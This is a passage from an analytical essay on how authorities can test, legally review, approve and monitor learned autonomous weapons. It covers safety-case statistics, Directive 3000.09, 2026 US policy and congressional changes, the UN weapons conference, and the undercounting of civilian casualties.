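| Unresolved doubts | No trial included a bus covered in mud and luggage, and field trials have checked the simulator only on common errors |

The fleet narrowly meets its tolerance, since a rate of 1.0 per 100,000 gives a 9.5 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 engagements. The simulation estimate is lower, but it cannot replace the test bound, because it is a best guess from a simulator that may be wrong. The reviewer also can't lower the bound to account for the radar check, because the check was running during the trials and the bound already includes whatever protection it gives.

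### The weakest link

To find the weakest part of the case, the reviewer can change one assumption at a time and recalculate.

| Change | Upper bound per 100,000 engagements | Chance of a catastrophe in 10,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 9.5% |
| The trials overlap so much that 3,000 are worth only 1,500 | 2.0 | 18% |
| The enemy uses decoys in 1 engagement in 100, and 1 in 500 of those ends in catastrophe | 3.0 | 26% |
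| A crowd is within reach in 1 engagement in 10 | 10.0 | 63% |

The weakest part of the evidence is the estimated share of engagements that will occur near crowds. This share affects the estimate of civilian harm more than any other input, and no test of the weapon can check it because it depends on where people will be during a war.

On this evidence, the reviewer should probably refuse the use described in the claim and consider a narrower one. In an area where a crowd is within reach in only 1 engagement in 1,000, the bound falls to 0.1 per 100,000, which leaves roughly a tenfold margin for other mistakes. The reviewer could also turn the assumption into a condition by allowing commanders to launch only if that day's surveillance shows the roads are still nearly empty.

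A safety case can mislead if its authors write it to support a decision already made. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod surveillance aircraft when one of them caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that their safety case missed key dangers. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An authority can counter this by paying a separate team to argue that the weapon is unsafe.

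### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore find the same munition lawful against radars in a desert and unlawful on a busy road. The treaty does not specify a method, and states do not have to publish their reviews. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its policy requires a legal review of new weapons.

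Lawyers can review most weapons as objects and leave the choice of target to the soldier. They ask, for example, whether a bullet causes needless suffering and whether a soldier can aim it accurately enough. A learned autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so lawyers also need to know how often it mistakes civilians for targets. Engineers can give them an upper bound on that rate, but the treaty contains no failure rate to compare it with, so a lawyer who accepts 1 in 95,000 has no obvious legal ground for rejecting 1 in 50,000.

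The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006) extends the duty of legal review to weapons that a state modifies after their first review. Retraining also makes the review harder, because nobody can tell from a retrained model's code whether the change matters. A workable rule would be to repeat the legal review whenever the new version needs new trials to support its safety case.

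On the usual reading of Article 36, reviewers have to consider only a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. But on wartime roads, expected use includes encountering refugees and enemy deception, the situations for which testers have the least evidence.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires most autonomous weapons to pass two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three senior officials must approve the weapon at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

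The fleet in the running example would need both approvals. Some defensive weapons do not, such as a supervised gun that protects a base against incoming missiles, and neither do semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but a weapon that searches for any tank of a given model counts as autonomous, because the directive treats a model of tank as a class.

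Before development, the officials check that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and takes account of risks to anyone who is not a target. If the weapon can't stay within the intended area and time, it must also end the engagement or get its operator's input before continuing. Before fielding, the officials check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They also need evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly when it does something unintended, a completed legal review, and a plan for monitoring changes in its surroundings and use.

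The directive sets no numerical failure rate. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence", and developers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The research under secretary is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so unpublished numbers may exist. No single number could sensibly cover both a ship's missile defence and a munition on a country road, but the directive could require each programme to state its own tolerance. Without a stated tolerance, two reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same 3,000 failure-free trials.

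Other parts of the directive also require judgement. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those already approved, but the directive doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a substantial difference. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the armed forces intend to use them, so a weapon that could select its own targets might avoid the review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

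Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply any of this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but by early December no reliable public report had confirmed that the new version existed, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

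The memorandum requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test artificial intelligence and make sure it is reliable and controllable. These requirements could conflict in a revision. Officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods for national security systems. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "without failure, under given conditions" but, like the directive, gives no failure rate.

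A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trigger such an incident to get an ally to expel American forces.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. In the new edition, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon expects systems in which artificial intelligence starts an action and a human monitors it. It also says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but warns commanders against relying too heavily on a machine's output.

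### The bills in Congress

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write much of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted most of the two Democratic senators' text in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had still not settled the final text in October, when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described it.

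Under the Coons–Reed bill, the under secretary for research alone would verify each weapon, but would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding it. The under secretary also oversees research priorities for autonomy, so one office would both promote these weapons and decide whether to refuse them. The bill sorts weapons into two levels by how much danger they would pose to people if they failed, regardless of how often they fail.

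A verification would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". At 100 engagements a day, the fleet could carry out about 110,000 before the verification expired, eleven times the number for which the authority set its tolerance.

The bill would let the defense secretary exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. To make that finding honestly, the secretary would need reasonably good estimates of the failure rates of the weapon and the alternatives, but the bill does not specify how to obtain them.

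### Who runs the tests

Both the Coons–Reed bill and the Senate draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The director's office is independent of the programmes that develop weapons, but it is losing staff and may lose funding. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. An office of 46 people can read a developer's test report, but it would struggle to design thousands of different crowded scenes or argue over which results count as failures.

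Other parts of the Pentagon's oversight are also understaffed. Its responsible-AI division had filled three of ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which summarises a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The auditors also surveyed officials from ten projects, including some that identify targets. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, so those answers may change before fielding.

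Hegseth is creating a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of unmanned weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want, the defense secretary could delegate powers he already has. The Senate draft would give a similar command authority over operational testing, so the organisation that wanted a weapon would also judge whether it had passed.

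This arrangement has some merit, because troops who will stand near a weapon have a strong reason to find its faults and know field conditions better than officials in Washington do. But they have less reason to look for faults that endanger only civilians on the other side.

The command's planners have written that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions work well for comparing hit rates, but a weapon with ten times the permitted catastrophe rate would complete a 200-engagement exercise without a catastrophe about 98 percent of the time.

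### The November 2026 conference

No international agreement sets a standard of evidence either. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, its members gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, Anews reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the group's mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

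Supporters of a treaty had wanted much more. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A group of seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a United Nations resolution that, by the ICRC's account, called for negotiations on an instrument. The gap between 98 and 163 suggests that many governments support talks but have not committed to a binding result.

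The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on a short timetable, and the convention's members decide by consensus. States that have the technology are reluctant to be restricted, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Russia's procedural objections also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the ICRC asked states to draft binding rules within a year and later said they had missed an opportunity. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are unpredictable. States that adopted the second ban would still need to agree on what evidence shows that a weapon is predictable enough. One way would be to require a safety case with a stated tolerance and operating conditions.

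### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon also had a dispute over reliability with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, the maker of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang writes that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March. A US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by about the start of October, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

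Bloomberg reports that Anthropic insists the technology isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons". The company also holds that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon told Bloomberg in June that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its artificial intelligence does not autonomously select or strike targets. It was responding to questions about the targeting doctrine, not directly to Anthropic.

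If the Pentagon's description is accurate, Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have little effect on the military's current operations. The harder disagreement is about who decides when the technology is ready. NSPM-11 requires the government to ensure that no company can block or disable software that troops depend on. That is a reasonable concern, since a supplier that changed its mind during a war could put soldiers in danger, and voters cannot remove its executives. But a supplier may know more than its customer about how its model fails, and an authority that ignored its warnings would review the weapon with less evidence.

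In Bloomberg's account, neither side gives a failure rate or operating conditions, so outsiders cannot check the claim about reliability. Better test results could eventually answer that part of Anthropic's objection, but they could not settle whether a human should make the final decision.

### The cost of waiting

A long review can also cause harm. Soldiers may die because a better weapon is still being tested, and an enemy may field its own weapons first. Civilians may die too if the army keeps using a less accurate weapon in the meantime.

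A September 2026 memo from Hegseth on weapons that shoot down drones requires commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also says lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. These rules make sense for a base under drone attack, where the danger of waiting is obvious. If they applied to autonomous weapons in general, they would push officials towards approval unless officials also had to sign an explanation when they approved a request.

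Whether fielding a weapon now or testing it longer would kill fewer civilians depends largely on the chance of a hidden flaw. Suppose an army's artillery kills an average of 0.1 civilians per engagement. A new learned weapon would kill an average of 0.05 if it works as intended, but 0.5 if it has a hidden flaw. The army expects 10,000 engagements over the next year, and six more months of testing would reveal any such flaw.

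| Decision | Expected civilian deaths if the chance of a flaw is 20% | If it is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Field the new weapon now | 1,400 | 590 |
| Test for six months, then field it if it is sound | 800 | 755 |
| Keep using artillery | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Testing first saves lives only if the chance of a serious flaw is above about 6 percent. Below that, the delay causes more deaths than the testing prevents. Advocates of fielding the system quickly are therefore right that delay can kill civilians, but they need good evidence that a serious flaw is unlikely, and much of that evidence comes from testing. The tests also have to catch most serious flaws. If they caught only half, the 800 deaths in the table would rise to 1,000, which is no better than keeping the artillery.

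Adding up deaths also leaves out how unfair early fielding is to civilians, who face whatever the tests missed. The army can reduce that unfairness by starting where few civilians could be hurt, for example with attacks on radars in open desert, while it continues to test the weapon for use on roads. Hegseth's memo allows conditional and time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The fleet's first approval might cover 200 engagements, allow no more than ten active munitions at once, and expire unless investigators had checked who was killed.

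## Detecting civilian harm after fielding and deciding when to stop

Using an autonomous weapon in the field produces evidence about civilian harm only if someone looks for it. A driverless-car company usually learns when one of its cars hits somebody, because victims, passengers or police report it. An army that sends a munition against a vehicle far behind enemy lines may receive only a final image, which the classifier has labelled as an armoured vehicle. If the vehicle was a bus, the army will count the strike as a success until somebody reaches the site and the army believes their report.

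### A ground survey in Iraq

By late 2017 the American-led coalition against Islamic State had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal checked that figure by visiting nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, according to Common Dreams (2017). In three areas that Islamic State had controlled, they tried to find every strike, including those that nobody had complained about. The areas were downtown Qaiyara, Shura, and the Aden district of east Mosul, according to Khan in PBS's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign*.

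They found 103 strikes and gave coalition analysts the coordinates and dates to learn which ones the coalition had carried out. The analysts classed 30 as "probable" coalition strikes, six of which had killed at least 21 civilians in total, according to the extract in Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of ‘precision’ bombings* (2018). A looser match, within 600 metres, gave 65 strikes, 15 of which had killed at least 54 civilians in total. Either way, about one strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the coalition reported. Khan told PBS that about half of the harmful strikes had no discernible target nearby, which points more to faulty intelligence than to poor aim.

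The sample of 30 probable strikes is small. If it were random, the 95 percent interval around six in 30 would run from 8 to 39 percent, though even 8 percent is 12 times the official rate. The three areas were not chosen at random, which is a more serious limit. Gopal told The Real News Network that they were broadly representative, but strikes in towns probably kill civilians more often than strikes on desert positions do. Part of the factor of 31 may therefore come from the choice of areas rather than from harm the coalition missed.

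There is little doubt that the military undercounted civilian deaths. The New York Times later obtained the military's assessments and found that officials had dismissed many allegations after little evaluation. Its reporters visited a sample of the sites and found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted.

### Official and independent counts since 2025

The gap looks smaller in Yemen. Against the 153 civilian deaths that the Pentagon (now the Department of War) confirmed for its campaign there from March to May 2025, Brown University's Costs of War project counted 208 and the Yemen Data Project at least 238. Airwars documented at least 224, according to Middle East Eye (2025). (The figure of 258 that CBS News attributed to Airwars for this campaign appears to be its count for the 23 years before it.)

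These independent totals exceed the official one by 36 to 56 percent, but most of the official deaths come from two strikes too large to overlook. The incident counts are less reassuring. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 American strikes, and the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* confirms that only three of them harmed civilians. If each of the 15 incidents still under assessment proves to be one harmful strike, the share of strikes known to have harmed civilians will rise from about one in 113 to one in 19.

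The report also came out more than a year after the strikes. At 100 engagements a day, the fleet in the running example would complete all its approved engagements in 100 days, so official confirmation that took a year would come too late to stop it.

Any count also depends on whom the attacker regards as a civilian. According to CBS News, American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific caused about 120 casualties in 2025. The government says the boats carried drug traffickers, and the Pentagon's report records no civilian casualties from the strikes. If an army's monitors have to accept its classification of the dead, they cannot record a misidentification that the army denies.

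Nobody can yet compare official and independent totals of civilian deaths for 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) says that the year's deaths belong in the Pentagon's next annual report. HRANA, a US-based monitoring group, counted at least 1,701 civilians killed in Iran between 28 February and 7 April, according to Common Dreams' *Vance Says US 'Never Targets Civilians'*, but that total is not limited to American strikes. In May the American commander of the war said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026).

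### What an empty record is worth

If an army notices a share *d* of its catastrophes, a fleet with a true catastrophe rate of *p* will show a recorded rate of only *pd*. After *n* engagements with no recorded catastrophe, the usual bound of 3/*n* applies to the recorded rate, so the bound on the true rate is

*p* ≤ 3 / (*nd*).

| Share of catastrophes noticed | Upper bound after 10,000 engagements with none recorded | Fully investigated engagements that would give the same bound |
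|---|---|---|
| All | 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Half | 6 in 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 30 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 31 | 93 in 10,000 | About 320 |

In the last row, the fleet could have caused 93 catastrophes and still have a 5 percent chance of having recorded none. That bound is nearly 900 times the tolerance. One in 31 is probably too pessimistic for catastrophes, since the harmful strikes in Khan and Gopal's sample killed three or four people on average, and outsiders are more likely to report a strike that kills 40 people on a bus. But an army cannot estimate its own *d* from only the incidents it noticed.

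One solution is to send investigators to randomly chosen engagements, whether or not anybody has reported harm. If only one catastrophe in 31 is normally noticed, about 320 thorough investigations that found no catastrophe would provide as much evidence about the catastrophe rate as 10,000 engagements in which none was noticed.

Where investigators can't go, analysts can estimate the number of harmful engagements by comparing two independent lists. Suppose the army has recorded 20 and a monitoring group has recorded 40, with 10 on both lists. The army found a quarter of the group's cases, so if it also found a quarter of all cases, the true total is about 80. This estimate will be too low if the army and the group tend to miss the same victims, such as families buried under a collapsed house in a district without telephone service.

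### How the American military looks for harm

After a strike, American forces carry out a combat assessment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019) divides this into assessments of damage to the target, collateral damage and the munition's effectiveness. The results can lead to a recommendation to attack again. The legal researcher Jonathan Kwik writes in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025) that, in practice, most such assessments concentrate on whether the attack achieved its military objective.

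The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) established a separate procedure across the armed forces for assessing civilian harm. According to the annual casualty report, a cell at each regional command gathers reports from troops, the press, charities and social media. Staff first look for an American operation that matches the place and time of the reported harm, and if they find none, they may recommend closing the case. Otherwise, people not directly involved assess whether American forces "more likely than not" caused the harm. A commander can order a fuller investigation, and staff can reopen a case when new information arrives.

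The matching step could fail for a learned autonomous weapon. A munition that lost its track, or chose a target where nobody expected one, may have exploded far from any strike the army planned. Unless it transmitted its position until the end, staff could conclude in good faith that no American operation took place nearby.

This procedure relies heavily on outside information. All six reports of civilian harm that the US Africa Command acted on in 2025 came from civil society groups or public sources. The units involved in the three strikes in Yemen did not visit the sites or interview witnesses because the area was contested. Armies want autonomous weapons partly for places their own people can't reach, so investigators will often be unable to reach the sites either.

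The Pentagon has also cut the staff who do this work. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains assessors and collects lessons, had about 40 people in January 2025 and nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The report describes this as a cut of approximately two-thirds, but its staffing figures give 78 percent. The wider civilian-protection programme had a little under 200 people before the cuts, according to Defense One (2026). The Pentagon also ended work on a shared platform for civilian-harm data that had been on track for first use in October 2025 (Department of War Inspector General, 2026). Without shared records, a command in one region may not learn that the same weapon has already made a similar mistake in another.

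The Center has tried to do more work with fewer staff. In one exercise, an AI assistant it developed cut by 97 percent the time staff needed to validate information about civilians in the area. That could help planners before a strike, but faster data processing can't reveal deaths that nobody has reported. A study the Center commissioned suggests that in a large war, armies may have to assess civilian harm across whole operations instead of incident by incident. This may be realistic, but a total for an operation doesn't show which weapon killed whom, so nobody could use it to decide whether to suspend a particular weapon.

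### Monitoring a learned weapon

The authority should therefore require more from a learned weapon than these procedures provide. Kwik suggests that such systems log every input and output, much as airliners carry flight recorders. For a munition, the log should include the software version, position, sensor images, scores, and any attack that a safeguard blocked. The munition must transmit all this before impact, because the explosion destroys its memory. If jamming prevents that, monitors should record the outcome as unknown, because counting it as a success would make the weapon look safest where the enemy jams most.

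Near misses provide evidence much sooner than deaths do. If the radar check has blocked 198 attacks on buses and testers know that it catches 99 percent of such attacks, about two have probably got through. Monitors should also look at buses whose scores fell just below the threshold for attack, since slightly different light might have raised those scores above it.

People outside the unit that launched the munition should then compare the logs with hospital records, local news and the findings of groups such as Airwars. For each harmful engagement, they need to establish whether the cause was a misidentification, a malfunction, civilians near a lawful target, or a human error such as the outdated record in Minab. They also need to find out whether other copies of the weapon share the cause. If the weapon misidentified a bus, every copy probably has the same fault, whereas a broken fin may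 affect only one munition.

Monitors can also check the assumptions behind the approval before anyone dies. The fleet's safety case assumed that at most one engagement in 100 would have a crowd within reach, so the first 500 engagements should include about five such cases at most. If the logs show 15, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because a count that high would occur less than once in 4,000 times if it were true.

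### A rule for stopping

A *sequential stopping rule* fixes in advance how much evidence triggers a suspension, and it accounts for constant checking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed such rules during the Second World War. They prevent the arguments over every incident that will arise if the authority waits until the record looks bad. They also avoid the problem with repeating an ordinary statistical test after each engagement, which is that the authority will eventually suspend even an acceptable weapon by chance.

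Catastrophes are too rare for routine monitoring, so the rule could count wrongful attacks of any size. Suppose the authority would accept one wrongful attack in 1,000 engagements but not five in 1,000. The authority starts with a score of 1. Each wrongful attack multiplies the score by 5, because it is five times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one. Each engagement without a wrongful attack multiplies the score by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. The authority suspends the fleet when the score reaches 20.

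| Wrongful attacks | The fleet stops if they occur within about |
|---|---|
| 2 | 57 engagements |
| 3 | 460 engagements |
| 4 | 860 engagements |
| 5 | 1,260 engagements |

An acceptable weapon has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, however long the army uses it. The bad weapon would reach it after roughly 900 engagements on average.

A long clean record can make this rule slow to react. After 1,000 engagements without a wrongful attack, the score is only 0.018, and if the enemy then finds a decoy that works, the rule stops the fleet only after five wrongful attacks in quick succession. The authority can prevent this by never letting the score fall below 1, but this causes more false alarms. Poor detection is harder to fix. If monitors notice only a third of wrongful attacks, the bad weapon appears to make 1.7 wrongful attacks per 1,000 engagements, and the rule may never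 stop it.

A single catastrophe can be enough to justify suspending the whole fleet. Suppose the authority initially saw a 5 percent chance that the shared model has a flaw that causes a catastrophe in one engagement in 500, and otherwise expected the fleet just to meet its tolerance. A flawed fleet has a 63 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in its first 500 engagements, while a sound one has a chance of about 0.5 percent. If a catastrophe occurs in that time, the probability of a flaw rises from 5 to about 86 percent. The authority would then expect 16 more catastrophes if the fleet continued through its remaining 9,500 engagements. Suspending only the unit that launched the munition would hardly help, because every other unit uses the same model.

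Aviation regulators have faced the same choice. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after flight-control software used on every 737 MAX repeatedly pushed its nose down. American regulators let the rest of the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157.

Suspending a weapon in wartime carries the same risks to soldiers and civilians as delaying its approval, and an enemy who knows the rule for suspension could fake a massacre to ground the fleet. For these reasons, the first response to a credible report should be a short pause while independent staff check the logs. If they find a fault confined to one munition, the fleet could resume quickly. If they can't establish the cause, the authority should assume that all copies have the same fault.

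### Which changes need new tests

Directive 3000.09 lists changes that require a new senior review. The list is also a sensible guide to testing, although the tests needed depend on the change. A retrained classifier needs new recognition trials in all the approved conditions. A larger warhead might leave recognition unchanged, but engineers would have to measure again how far its effects extend and recalculate how often a crowd falls within that range. Moving from summer to winter, or facing a new kind of decoy, requires trials in those conditions even if the software is unchanged.

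Kwik adds that a review may become outdated even when neither the weapon nor its surroundings have changed, because people discover a flaw that was in the model all along. He calls this an *epistemic transformation* and points out that most rules on repeating a review would not cover it. A confirmed misidentification of a kind that testers never saw should therefore be enough to trigger new tests.

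### Learning from the first deaths

Kwik's *Iterative Assessment* is a framework for acting on such discoveries. In his hypothetical example, several platoons use drones in one region for a month. The drones have passed extensive tests, including some with typical local clothing. But one traditional pattern, seen from a particular angle, makes the classifier misidentify civilians, and the drones kill several of them. Each platoon commander sees an isolated accident and keeps using the drones.

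The framework has two parts. Under *Iterative Review*, lawyers treat approval as provisional, keep collecting data from the field, and revise their conclusions accordingly. In this case, they might ban the drones from regions where people wear such clothing. Kwik expects this review to take longer than the month in question, so commanders also need *Iterative Assessment in Deployment*, which means tracking civilian harm, sharing reports with other units and superiors, and responding before the next attack.

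Platoons can react to wrongful attacks much sooner if they share reports. If ten platoons each wait for a third wrongful attack by their own drones, there could be 20 such attacks before any of them reacts. If they pool their reports, they can all react after the third. Kwik argues that even a commander whose own drones have never failed must act, because those drones run the same algorithm as the ones that did.

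He considers several responses reasonable. One commander might stop using the drones, another might launch them only after surveillance has found no local civilians in the area, and a third might use them only in defence where no civilians are present. But it would be unreasonable to keep launching them after checking only that nobody is wearing distinctive clothing. At that point the commanders know the victims were local civilians but don't yet know whether the clothes were the cause. They should act on the broadest plausible explanation until investigators have narrowed it down.

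One objection is that this framework lets armies learn from failures that harm civilians. Kwik compares Iterative Review to drug certification, but volunteers in drug trials consent to the risk, and researchers watch them closely. The civilians in his example have not consented, and the army discovers the flaw when its system kills them. Kwik accepts that the framework does not prevent first failures. He answers that it adds to the existing duties of testing and precaution, and that an army can still decide not to use a system that seems too risky.

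That answer is persuasive for a flaw that serious testing missed, since refusing to learn from the first deaths would lead to more. It is much weaker if officials use the promise of later monitoring to justify testing less beforehand. The law also gives armies a reason not to find out whom they have killed, although the framework assumes they want to know. As Kwik explains, commanders cannot be criminally liable for ignoring a risk they did not know about, so an army may protect its officers by not tracking casualties.

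An authority could counter this by making approval lapse automatically when monitoring stops. It could also commit in advance to paying victims' families, which would shift at least some of the burden of learning onto the army. American commanders can make such payments, but the law does not require them to. The Pentagon's casualty report states that payments were "not appropriate" for any of the three strikes in Yemen.
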